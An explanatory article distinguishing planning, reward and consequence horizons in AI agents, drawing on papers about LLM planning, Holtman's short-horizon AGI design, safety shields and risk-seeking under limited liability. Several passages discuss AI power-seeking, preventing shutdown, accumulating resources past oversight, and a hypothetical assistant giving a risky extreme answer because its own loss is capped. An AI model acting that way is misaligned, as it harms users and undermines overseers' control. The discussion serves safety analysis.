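# Planning horizon, reward horizon and consequence horizon: three meanings of short-sightedness in AI agents

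## What the three horizons are

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective. Examples include a chess program, a thermostat, and a language model with login details for a company's servers. Researchers often describe agents as short-sighted, or *myopic*. AI safety researchers see some hope in this trait, because an agent that takes no account of next year has no obvious reason to spend this year gathering power to use then.

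People use "myopic" to mean at least three things. An agent has a short planning horizon if it searches only a few steps ahead before it acts. It has a short reward horizon if its objective counts only what happens soon. It has a short consequence horizon if its actions have only brief effects, though this is hardly a fact about the agent, since it depends on the action and the surrounding world. Any one of these horizons can be short while the other two are long.

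### Agents, states and rewards

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out a version of the usual model, in which an agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an *action*, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far. The best policy collects the most reward over the agent's lifetime, or the most on average if chance is involved.

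It is simpler to replace everything that has happened so far with a *state*, one of the ways the world could be. In the *Agent Design Space* section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2023) include the agent's memory and beliefs in the state of the world, alongside the environment. If the state holds everything about the past that is relevant to the future, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. This is the *Markov* assumption, and most of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward) starts from it.

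Suppose an automatic controller manages a reservoir that is either full or empty. While the reservoir is full, the controller can hold the water for a reward of 1 per step or drain it for a single reward of 3. An empty reservoir earns nothing and, in this first version of the example, never refills.

### Planning horizon

The planning horizon is the number of steps into the future that an agent's search or model covers when it chooses an action. Write it n. A planner with horizon n can value a state s by working backwards from the point where its search stops:

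V₀(s) = h(s)

Vₙ(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × E[Vₙ₋₁(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and E averages over chance. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1. Where the search ends, the planner adds the *terminal value* h, an estimate of all later reward. A planner without a terminal value sets h to zero, so it chooses as if no reward came after that point.

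With γ = 0.9, one step of search and no terminal value, the controller compares a reward of 3 for draining with 1 for holding, and drains. The correct terminal value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for a full reservoir that the controller never drains, and 0 for an empty one. When this is added, holding scores 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and draining scores 3, so the controller holds. It still searches only one step ahead, so its far-sightedness comes entirely from the terminal value.

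A second step of search would also have kept the controller from draining. "Hold now, drain next" scores 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which beats the 3 for draining now, so the controller holds. The same calculation gives the same result at every later step, so the controller keeps planning to drain at the next step but never does.

The textbook usage fits this definition. Poole and Mackworth define the planning horizon as how far the agent "looks into the future" when it decides what to do, and they sort agents into four kinds. Non-planning agents ignore the future. Finite-horizon planners look a fixed number of stages ahead, like a doctor who has time for one test and then a treatment. Indefinite-horizon planners look ahead a finite number of stages that isn't known in advance, like a robot that has to reach a room but can't tell how many moves it will take. Infinite-horizon planners plan on going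 on forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot from falling over. Poole and Mackworth call a planner that looks exactly one step ahead "myopic".

Even here, the horizons are easy to confuse. The *Planning Horizon* section of the book's first edition described the term as how far ahead the agent "considers the consequences of its actions", a line missing from the 2023 edition. A hurried reader could mistake this for a statement about how far the consequences reach. Both editions also use the example of a dog, which will run to its owner for a reward but plausibly does not act for goals a few months off. The example leaves open whether the dog fails to foresee those months or foresees them but gives them no weight. The distinction matters a good deal for an AI agent, because better search would fix the first problem but not the second.

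### Reward horizon

The reward horizon is how far into the future outcomes count in the agent's objective. A designer can impose it as a hard cut-off, so that the agent maximises the sum of its next T rewards and nothing after them. The commoner choice is discounting, where the agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting has no sharp cutoff, so people summarise it by an effective length. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this quantity the effective horizon. Hutter treats it as a time scale that comes with any such discount, and motivates the discount by survival. If γ is the agent's chance of surviving each cycle, later rewards are worth less because the agent may not be there to collect them, and 1/(1−γ)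 is its expected lifetime.

In the reservoir example, if γ = 0.5 and the controller can search without limit, holding forever is worth 1/(1−0.5) = 2 and draining at once is worth 3. Holding for a while before draining is worth less than draining at once (2.5 with one step of holding). The controller therefore drains at once, because although its search covers every empty year that follows, the objective gives those years almost no weight. The choice switches at γ = 2/3, where the effective length is 3 and holding forever is worth the same as draining at once.

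The effective length is only a rough guide, because discounting shrinks the weight of distant rewards but never reduces it to zero. With γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. A reward a hundred steps away has a weight of only about 0.00003, but a reward of 38,000 at that distance would still outweigh a reward of 1 today.

A hard cut-off does make the controller indifferent to everything after it, and this changes its behaviour. Suppose the controller adds up reward over exactly ten steps, without discounting, and can search all ten. Its best plan is to hold for nine steps and drain on the tenth, for a total of 12. The reservoir then stays empty forever, but the total doesn't include those later steps.

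The effective horizon also depends on how much time each decision covers. *Control Frequency Adaptation* studies agents that repeat each action for k steps, and gives their effective horizon as 1/(1−γᵏ). With γ = 0.9, raising k from 1 to 2 cuts the horizon from 10 decisions to about 5.3. Each decision now lasts two steps, though, so the horizon covers almost the same amount of time. Two agents' horizons can be compared only if they are measured in the same unit of time.

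Designers have reasons unrelated to safety to make the reward horizon finite, though an infinite one might seem more principled. In an example from Hutter, an agent that works √l days in a row may then take l days of holiday, and only holidays earn reward. If its lifetime is 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With a longer lifetime, the best plan is to work longer first. With an infinite lifetime, the agent puts off the holiday forever and earns no reward.

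### Consequence horizon

The consequence horizon is how long an action keeps the world measurably different from a stated *baseline*, such as the agent doing nothing. It has no settled formal definition comparable to n or γ, so this is a working definition.

The consequence horizon of an action is defined by comparing two runs of the world from the same state, one with the action and one with the baseline. The agent follows the same policy afterwards in both. Let Pₖ and Bₖ be the probability distributions over world states k steps later in the action run and the baseline run, and let D(Pₖ, Bₖ) be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a small threshold ε, the consequence horizon is the smallest k such that D(Pⱼ, Bⱼ) < ε for every j ≥ k.

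For the reservoir, suppose the baseline is that the controller keeps holding. After a draining, the reservoir is certainly empty in that run and certainly full in the baseline run, so D = 1 at every later step. No k meets the condition, so the consequence horizon has no end. This makes the action *irreversible*, because the reservoir can never be full again.

If the reservoir instead refills after one empty step, the consequence horizon of draining it drops from infinity to two steps, because the effect of any single draining is gone by then. Both agents' planning and reward horizons stay the same. The controller with γ = 0.5 still drains, since draining whenever the reservoir is full is now worth 4, against 2 for holding. The patient controller with γ = 0.9 switches to draining, since 3 every other step beats 1 every step.

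An action can have a much shorter consequence horizon than the policy that chose it. Each draining of the reservoir now has a brief effect, but a controller that drains it at every chance keeps it empty half the time for as long as the controller runs.

The horizon also depends on the threshold ε. If an empty reservoir refills with probability one half at each step, D halves every step and never reaches zero. The horizon is then 6 steps with ε = 0.05 and 8 with ε = 0.01. An observer also has to choose which features of the world to track, since "measurably different" means different in one of those features. If the description included the position of each water molecule, nearly every action would leave some difference forever, and the idea would be useless.

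The closest published definition comes from *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023), which studies agents that set drug doses. It defines κ as the time an action's effect takes to fall below a given threshold. It assumes that the effect of a dose shrinks by a constant factor λ at each step and that the effects of separate doses add up. A dose leaves no lasting effect if λ = 0 and a permanent one if λ = 1. The paper also notes that κ depends on the size of the dose. If λ = 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the effect of a dose of 1 falls below the threshold after 4 steps, and that of a dose of 5 after 11. The working definition above differs because it compares whole distributions of world states and specifies the baseline. In the dosing model, the baseline is implicitly not giving the dose.

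Basu and colleagues care about κ because a controller that reads only a patient's current blood glucose misses the insulin still working from earlier injections, which can lead to an overdose. They add a running total of past doses, each faded by λ, to what the agent observes, so that its state includes the lasting effects of those doses. In a toy task of pushing a block across a slippery floor, the same learning algorithm did consistently better with a similar total of its past actions than without it. They did not change how far ahead the agent planned or how it valued the future.

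Consequence horizons can vary widely between actions in a single machine. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a plant in which a change to the water's flow rate takes hold within about five minutes, and the effects of the old setting disappear as quickly. But operators could change the chiller sequence, the order in which the chillers switch on and off, only every few weeks, and it had to satisfy limits on how the chillers shared the work over several weeks. The team left chiller sequencing out of its live experiment because its time scale was too far from that of the other actions.

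Hutter calls an environment *forgetful* if its next response eventually stops depending on the early part of the history, given everything that has happened since. This limits how much of the past a predictor must remember, but an action's effects can still last indefinitely. The original reservoir, which never refills, stays empty once drained. It is still forgetful, because anyone who can see that it is empty today can predict tomorrow's state without knowing who drained it or when.

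### Late effects and long effects

Basu and colleagues distinguish an effect's *delay*, or how late it begins, from its *prolongedness*, or how long it lasts. For example, a drug can take minutes or hours to reach its target and bind there before it has any effect, and it then keeps acting after dosing stops.

Suppose the reservoir controller can set a timer that opens the valve after fifty steps, and that the reservoir refills after one empty step. The water level shows no effect for fifty steps, the reservoir is empty for one step, and then everything is as before. The consequence horizon, which runs from the action to the end of its effects, is 52 steps, though the disturbance itself lasts only one. A planner with one step of search and no terminal value cannot detect the disturbance. An agent with γ = 0.5 can foresee it perfectly but will give it a weight of about one in a quadrillion.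 Whether a short-sighted agent registers an effect at all therefore depends on how long the effect is delayed, while the amount of damage depends on how long it lasts.

Something in the state of the world must carry a late effect forward until it appears. The timer setting is part of that state, and it differs from the baseline from the moment the controller sets it. With a complete description of the state, the distance D can never grow over time. If the two runs ever have the same distribution over states, the same policy gives them the same future. Delay appears only when an observer tracks a few variables, such as the water level, and leaves out the one carrying the effect, such as the timer setting. In practice observers nearly always do this, so the delay is worth reporting next to the horizon.

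The "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR publishes for AI models measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. It is different from all three horizons described here.

### Earlier names for short-sightedness

Writers on AI safety have mostly used one word, "myopia", for all three horizons. The *Myopia* tag page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, describes myopia as short-sightedness "in planning and decision-making", then as a tendency to favour immediate outcomes, and then in its extreme form as considering only immediate rewards while disregarding future consequences. The description mentions planning, reward and consequences together, as if a system that is short-sighted in one sense must be short-sighted in the others.

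*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a post on the same forum, does better by separating *cognitive myopia*, how far ahead a model thinks when it predicts, from *value myopia*, how far ahead outcomes count when it assesses value. (The post's human author says that GPT-4 drafted most of the text, and vouches for the result.) These terms correspond closely to a short planning horizon and a short reward horizon. The post's other term, *consequence-blindness*, means choosing actions without regard to their effects on the future.

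Consequence-blindness is about whether an agent's choices depend on their effects, which is a separate matter from the consequence horizon, or how long those effects last. Suppose a reservoir controller has learned to copy a human operator from old logbooks. It drains when the operator would probably have drained, and it would make the same choice if draining had no effect on the water. This controller is completely consequence-blind, yet if the reservoir never refills, the effects of one of its actions will last forever. In contrast, the patient controller on the refilling reservoir weighs every effect of every action, but each effect is over in two steps.

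The post argues for consequence-blindness because it removes *instrumental incentives*, meaning reasons to bring something about because it helps with the objective. A model that ignores the effects of its actions gains nothing by collecting resources or preventing its own shutdown. The post acknowledges that this does not rule out power-seeking behaviour, since a consequence-blind model that predicts what a power-seeking person would do next will still output power-seeking actions. How long the effects of those actions last then depends on the environment.

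### Next-token training as an illustration

The post's running example is the pretraining of large language models, in which a network learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The post argues that this training is short-sighted in only one of its senses, consequence-blindness, even though the objective sounds very short-sighted. Several groups have since tested parts of this argument.

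On value myopia, the post concludes that a language model "can and will" give up some accuracy on the next token to improve accuracy further on. The model works through a text position by position, and at each position it can use what it computed at earlier ones. During training, the error signal flows back along the same connections, so training adjusts the early computation partly to improve later predictions. In the post's example, a model starts retrieving facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as where it stands, as soon as the phrase "The Eiffel Tower" appears, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

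Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested this experimentally in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They call deliberate preparation *pre-caching*. Their rival explanation, *breadcrumbs*, is that what the model computes for the present token happens to be useful later as well. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ the network's weights as it uses them at position i, the full training signal is the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs with j ≥ i. The terms with j > i encourage preparation. They call training without these terms myopic, and the resulting loss of accuracy measures how much pre-caching matters.

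They first built an artificial task that a small network could hardly do without preparing in advance. At random positions, the right answer was a sum of sine functions of the ten previous inputs. When a tenth of the positions had such answers, the ordinary network had an error of 0.016 and the myopic one 0.97, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26. On natural language, models of about GPT-2's size did little pre-caching, and it became non-negligible only in larger models such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. So the post was right about the mechanism but too confident about how much it matters in small models. In the post's own informal trials on networks of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, myopic training also hurt performance minimally at the smallest size and more as size increased, but the post gives no figures.

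On cognitive myopia, the post argues that to predict the next move in a record of a good chess game, a model has to work out what the opponent would do several moves later. This gives models an incentive to think ahead but doesn't show that they do. Newer work has looked inside models for evidence that they do.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce both that word and a lead-up that fits it. The simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on whether "accountant" is coming. The 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3 chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest versions always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen found features inside the models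 that represented the coming word. Switching these features off disrupted correct uses of "an", and turning them up fivefold corrected many wrong ones. This meets the paper's strict definition of planning, with a horizon of about one word.

Writing rhyming couplets requires planning further ahead. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found a feature for "rabbit" that shaped a line before the model reached that word at the end. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but did not build the line towards it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a related test on three families of open models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest models, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, before the second line had begun. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with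 a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme took over in up to 63% of samples. The swap had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they need it, rather than from the information at the line break.

*What's the plan?* finds planning to be more widespread. In many models, steering the internal state can change which rhyme or answer the model is heading towards. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Ma and Rui could also steer the two models they classed as non-planning, as long as they did so at the rhyme word itself.

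The planning horizon also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's internal state before it answers has in common with its states later in the answer. The early state held information about tokens well past the next one when the task demanded a longer horizon, but mostly about the next token when only local syntax mattered. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them only modestly less myopic. So the label "next-token predictor" is a poor guide to a model's planning horizon, which seems to depend on its size, its architecture and the task. These experiments also cover only planning inside the network. A model that writes out a plan before acting can look much further ahead than they would detect.

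The post's claim of consequence-blindness has held up best for pure pretraining, where the training text already exists and the model's predictions cannot change it. A reader's comment under the post gives a toy example in which a model must predict two symbols in order. If the first is 0, the second is always 0, and if the first is 1, the second is hard to guess. A model that chose its predictions for their consequences would lean towards 0 to make the second prediction easier. Training does not encourage this, because the second prediction starts from the true first symbol, whatever the model guessed.

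That protection depends on the data being independent of the model. According to the post, it partly fails once models train on text that models wrote, and pure imitation may be uncompetitive with methods that add reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the effects of the model's output, so an agent trained this way has learned from consequences up to the reward horizon its designers chose. The choice of objective does not settle whether a model trained on a short reward horizon also plans over a short one.

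## Planners that search only a few steps ahead

The most direct way to make an agent short-sighted is to limit how far ahead it plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a "short time horizon agent" that plans N time steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. Holtman offers this design as one safety feature for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving.

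### Holtman's short time horizon agent

The agent acts in what Holtman calls the *learning world*, which for a deployed agent is the real one. It chooses its actions in a *planning world*, a model inside its own computer. At each time step it goes through the same cycle:

1. From its record of past states and actions, it learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action.
2. It starts a planning world at the current state and uses these predictions to project events N steps forward.
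3. It finds the policy with the highest expected total reward in that planning world.
4. It takes that policy's first action in the real world, adds the result to its record and starts again.

Holtman calls this *counterfactual* planning because the agent plans in a deliberately inaccurate world, one that ends after N steps when the real world continues. The agent can be strong in every other respect, with excellent predictions and formidable planning within those N steps.

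The agent maximises the expected sum of γᵗRₜ over the rewards in its planning world. If that world is endless, γ generally has to be below 1 to keep the sum finite, but if it lasts N steps, γ can equal 1 and every reward up to the last step can count in full. The search and the objective both end at step N, so the planning horizon and the reward horizon are equal by design.

Holtman claims three safety benefits for this. The first is easier oversight, because the agent never starts a project that pays off only after more than N steps. If N steps last a day, a supervisor who sees the agent renting extra servers can ask what it gains from them by tomorrow, and doesn't have to consider every ten-year strategy that starts with renting servers.

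The second benefit is a simpler reward function. Holtman mainly worries that any goal people write for a powerful agent will be slightly wrong, and that the agent may achieve it perfectly while causing serious harm as a side effect. A short horizon leaves people fewer things to get right. The designers of a one-day agent don't need to know what the world should look like in a century, because the agent doesn't plan that far ahead.

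The third benefit applies if people and the agent ever end up in all-out conflict. People who plan more than N steps ahead can prepare moves that take effect beyond the agent's planning horizon, and the agent will do nothing in advance to stop them.

Holtman doesn't say that any of this makes an agent safe by itself. Elsewhere in the paper he argues that no mechanism reduces the risk to zero, and that a powerful agent needs several redundant ones.

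The second benefit most needs testing. Holtman writes that a wrong stance on events that can only happen in the far future will have "no immediate safety implications". This is correct as a statement about the reward function, but only because the value of an event beyond step N never enters the sum, so it can't change what the agent does even if it is correct. For example, a one-day agent that runs a factory might have two ways to get rid of its waste, the cheaper of which will poison a well in ten years. The agent will choose the cheaper method whether its reward function includes an appropriately severe penalty for poisoned wells or leaves wells out. Holtman's claim is about what the agent aims at, and it implies no limit on what the agent's actions cause. In this example, the planning and reward horizons are one day, while the consequence horizon runs to decades.

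The word "immediate" also limits the claim. The planning world moves forward with the agent, so an event ten years away will eventually be a day away, and from then on the reward function's score for it affects what the agent does. That gives people ten years to correct the reward function, which is an advantage as long as the agent's earlier actions haven't already determined the outcome. In the factory example they have, because the waste has been in the ground for ten years by the time the poisoned well enters the planning world.

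The moving window also complicates the first benefit. An agent that replans at every step may never carry out any of its plans, like the reservoir controller that always postpones draining. An agent could also build up lasting capabilities through many purchases that each pay for themselves within a day. None of these purchases is a long-term plan in Holtman's sense, but a year of them might look very much like one.

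### How a terminal value extends a short search

Most practical planners with a short search differ from Holtman's agent because their designers assign a value, called the terminal value, to the state where the search ends. The standard engineering method is *receding-horizon control*, also known as model predictive control. The controller plans the next n steps, carries out the first, measures what happened and plans again from there. Holtman's agent is a receding-horizon controller too, but its terminal value is zero, whereas engineers commonly add one to the plan.

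With the correct terminal value, the reservoir controller needed only one step of search to act well in the long run. This is true in general. The optimal value V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s over the whole future. A planner that uses V\* as its terminal value can act optimally after a one-step search. V\* already accounts for the best choices at every later step, so searching further would not change what the planner does.

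Real planners have only an estimate of V\*. Suppose it is wrong by at most ε in any state. Each step of search counts one more actual reward before using the estimate and multiplies the error by γ, so after n steps the planner's scores are wrong by at most γⁿε. At worst, the planner overrates the action it chooses by that much and underrates the best action by the same amount, so the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most 2γⁿε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 10, this limit is 18 for one step of search, 11.8 for five and 7.7 for nine. A designer can lower the limit by making the planner search deeper or by improving the estimate.

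AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, combines search with learned value estimates. It searches forward from the current position, and where the search stops, a neural network estimates how the game will end. The program uses these estimates to compare the available moves. The network learned from the results of complete games that the program played against itself, so a pattern that tends to decide games at move 80 can affect the choice at move 20, even if the search stops well before move 80. The program can therefore give up a piece for an advantage that will appear long after its search ends. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, combines search and value estimates in a similar way but also has to learn its own model of the game.

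Holtman's three benefits all require the terminal value to stay at zero. If an engineer added an accurate terminal value to Holtman's agent without changing N, the agent would again make investments whose benefits arrive after step N, because the terminal value is higher in states where it has made them. Mistakes about the far future would matter again, since the terminal value would contain them, and opponents could no longer count on the agent to neglect a slow threat. Checking only the search depth would not reveal these changes, because N would be the same.

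Engineers have a strong incentive to do this, because planners with a terminal value tend to perform better. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how much search depth still matters once a terminal value is in place. In their main experiments, simulated robots have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A neural network proposes each action, and a safety check called a *shield* blocks any action that would leave the robot unable to get back to a safe state, for example by braking. When the shield blocks an action, a planner looks for a replacement by searching n steps ahead for the sequence that maximises

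r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

The planner considers only sequences that keep the robot in states the shield accepts. It uses Q, the neural network's own estimate of long-run reward, as the terminal value. In the paper's example, two routes around an obstacle look equally good as far as the search reaches, but one passes a puddle further on that would reduce the robot's reward. The planner takes the other route because Q reflects the puddle, which lies beyond the search's reach.

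The team compared planning horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps on their hardest task, in which the robot has to get through openings in two thick, rotating walls around the goal. The robot did much worse with one step than with five, earning less reward and setting off the shield more often. With nine steps it reached good performance sooner than with five, but it eventually did equally well with either.

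The planner failed at one step because Q was far from perfect, especially early in training. With a perfect terminal value, one step would have been enough. Some robots at that early stage got through the first wall and then spent much of their time trying to cross the second, retreating and getting stuck, because Q did not yet guide them reliably to the goal. Deeper search can make up for a poor estimate and matters less as the estimate improves, which fits the finding that five and nine steps performed equally well. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the expected loss from their planner's choices shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, the same factor as in the error calculation above.

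This result comes from one simulated task, in which the planner had a perfect model of a world without chance. The number of states to explore grows exponentially with the search depth n, and even at five steps the planner took about 0.4 seconds for each decision. Designers therefore have a practical reason to keep the search short and put their effort into the terminal value, which produces an agent with a short planning horizon and a long reward horizon.

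### Telling short search from heavy discounting

An observer who sees only an agent's actions may be unable to tell whether its planning horizon or its reward horizon is short. In the simplest case, a planner that searches n steps with no terminal value makes the same choices as a planner with unlimited search whose objective counts only the next n rewards. Holtman's agent can be described either way.

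Economists have the same difficulty with people. They usually explain a preference for earlier rewards by assuming that people discount later ones. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that poor foresight can produce much the same behaviour in someone who doesn't discount at all. Their imaginary agent cares about next year exactly as much as about today, but gets only a noisy impression s of how good an event will be. It combines this impression with the average value μ of events of that kind, and its best estimate of the event's value is

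μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + noise variance at delay t / variance among such events)

The agent's impression of an event is noisier the further off the event is, so the agent gives it less weight, D(t). If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay t, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), which is hyperbolic discounting, a well-known formula for human impatience. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who doesn't know about the noise and fits an ordinary discounting model to the agent's choices. The model fits perfectly, and the scientist reports D(t) as the agent's discount function.

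In one of their examples, a driver sees a pothole far ahead. Swerving now would mean a loss of 2, and hitting the pothole a loss of 4. Most potholes are minor and cause a loss of about 1, and from this distance she sees so poorly that her impression deserves only a tenth of the weight. On average she estimates the loss from hitting it at 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3. This is less than 2, so she stays on course and loses 4. An observer who knew how deep the pothole was might conclude that she didn't care about the next few seconds, but she would have swerved if she had known its depth.

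Noise would produce the same discount curve as a constant discount factor γ only if its variance grew exponentially with delay, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson call "heroic". The assumption may be more plausible for an AI planner, since errors in a learned model can compound from one step to the next.

Changing what the agent knows is a better test. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second when making abstract choices on a screen, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. If impatience were simply part of the monkeys' preferences, it should have appeared in both tasks.

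The model also predicts behaviour that discounting can't produce. Suppose that events of a certain kind are worth 1 on average, a particular one is really worth −1, and α = 0.1. When the event is close, the agent estimates its value accurately. At a delay of 10 its average estimate is zero, and at longer delays the average estimate is positive. An agent that discounted would give a bad event less weight as the delay grew, but would never assign it a positive value.

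A tester can change a software agent's search directly. If a deeper search or a better model makes the agent more patient while its objective stays the same, its planning horizon was the limit. This matters for safety because an agent that neglects next year because its search is too shallow could start planning that far ahead after a hardware upgrade, even if nobody changed its goals.

The agent's settings do not always resolve the question either, because designers sometimes use the discount factor to limit planning. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, studies planners that use a shorter horizon than the one their designers will judge them by. It treats a long horizon and a discount factor close to 1 as equivalent. With an exact model, shortening the horizon cannot improve the plans. But Jiang and colleagues show that when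 the planner has to estimate its model from data, a shorter horizon can lead to a better policy, even when judged by the original, longer one.

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while option B gives nothing now but has a 5% chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The designers judge outcomes with γ = 0.9, which makes that state worth 9 and B worth 0.45, so A is better. The agent doesn't know the true chance. It has tried B five times and, by luck, succeeded once, so it estimates 20%. Planning with γ = 0.9, it values B at 1.8 and wrongly chooses it. With γ = 0.5, the state is worth only 1, so the agent values B at 0.2 and correctly chooses A. The shorter horizon helps because it gives less weight to distant rewards, where the agent's bad estimate causes the largest errors.

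If the chance really were 20%, B would be worth 1.8 and the γ = 0.5 planner would lose 0.8 by choosing A. How much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon with an accurate model depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of the rewards and state changes that limit this loss.

An auditor who finds γ = 0.5 in an agent's code can't conclude that its designers want it to ignore the distant future. The designers may want good results over a long period and have found that γ = 0.5 achieves this with the data they have. With more data, they would have reason to raise γ.

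### Short search and irreversible harm

A planner that searches only a few steps ahead can cause permanent damage even when its objective is flawless. Consider a self-driving car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a road that ends at a wall, with no room to swerve. Its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s every second, so it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m to stop. Its planner searches two seconds ahead and assumes constant speed, so the search covers only 60 m of road. When the wall comes within that distance, the planner brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the wall at √(30² − 2 × 6 × 60) ≈ 13 m/s, or about 48 km/h.

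A car whose planner searches only two seconds ahead may detect a wall half a second after its last chance to stop. During that half-second, the car is in what roboticists call an *inevitable collision state*, from which every possible course of action ends in a crash. A larger penalty for crashing would not help, because the crash lies outside the search while the car can still avoid it.

Two seconds is enough at any speed up to 24 m/s. At 20 m/s, for example, the planner searches 40 m ahead and the car needs only 33 m to stop. A designer who tested the planner in town could easily conclude that it was safe, even though it would fail on a motorway.

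The roboticist Thierry Fraichard proposed three criteria for safe motion. A robot should consider its own dynamics, the future movements of the objects around it, and an unlimited time horizon. The two-second planner fails the first criterion because it ignores how long the car takes to stop, and the third because it ignores everything after two seconds.

Keeping the car safe over an unlimited horizon doesn't require an endless search. If the car can stop before the wall, it can stay there and never hit the wall. Even a very short search is therefore enough, provided the planner rejects any action after which the car could no longer stop in time.

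In the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, the shield predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to. It then simulates a fixed backup policy, such as full braking, from that state for a set number of steps and checks that the robot comes safely to rest. If the check fails, the robot rejects the action and does something safe instead. A robot that starts in a state from which it can recover will therefore always stay in such a state. The check has to cover the whole time to a stop, which is five seconds for the car, but it follows only one course of action, so it avoids the exponential growth in computation that a search involves. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how far ahead the planner searches for reward, which is why the comparison of planning horizons measured reward and use of the shield rather than crashes.

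The shield does depend on its model. If the model is of a dry road and the shield brakes 75 m from the wall, but the road is wet and the car slows by only 4 m/s every second, the car hits the wall at about 17 m/s, faster than the short-sighted car on the dry road. A shield also protects only against the harms its designers have specified. Braking has simple physics and a known safe end point, a standstill. An equivalent is much harder to define for an agent that manages a company's finances or servers.

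### Short horizons and the risk of ruin

The planner in the braking example failed to predict the danger, but a short horizon can also lead an agent to take a risk that it does predict. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that have to stay solvent. Each agent starts with a budget b, which changes with every reward or loss, and has to stop if the budget reaches zero. An agent can't lose more than it has, so for a reward R it effectively receives R or −b, whichever is larger. The paper calls this *limited liability*.

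One of the paper's examples is a choice between two coins. The silver coin always pays 1. The golden coin pays 10 half the time and loses 10 the other half, so its average payoff is zero. But an agent with a budget of 1 can lose only 1. In the last round, the golden coin leaves it with either 11 or 0, an average of 5.5, while the silver coin leaves it with 2. The golden coin is the better last-round choice for any budget below 8.

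An agent that goes bankrupt loses everything it could have earned in the remaining rounds. With a starting budget of 1, the golden coin is still the better first choice in a three-round game, with an expected final budget of 6.875 against 6.5 for silver, but silver is better in a ten-round game.

The paper's agents have a fixed final round, but an agent like Holtman's chooses at every step as if the end were N steps away. If it looks one round ahead in the ten-round game, it flips the golden coin in the first round and goes bankrupt half the time. If it wins, it has 11, chooses silver from then on and finishes with 20. It therefore finishes with 10 on average, while an agent that always chose silver would be certain to finish with 11.

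Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a more general version. Near the end of its horizon, an agent with a small enough budget chooses the action with the best upside, however bad the downside. A short horizon alone doesn't cause this, because an agent with a large budget picks the action with the best average. When an agent with a small budget has many rounds left, it instead becomes very cautious and gives up a good deal of reward to make sure it survives.

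This risk-seeking is dangerous mainly because someone else may have to cover the rest of the loss. When an agent with a budget of 1 loses 10, its owner may owe the other 9. The paper's second example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's remaining patience. The assistant can give a moderate answer or an extreme one, which has a 5% chance of a disaster scored at −100. Counting losses in full, the moderate answer is worth 7 on average and the extreme one 4.5. But with a budget of 10 and one exchange left, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the moderate answer is worth 8 to it and the extreme one 9, and it gives the extreme one. Scoring the disaster at −1,000 instead would make no difference, because the assistant's loss would still stop at 10.

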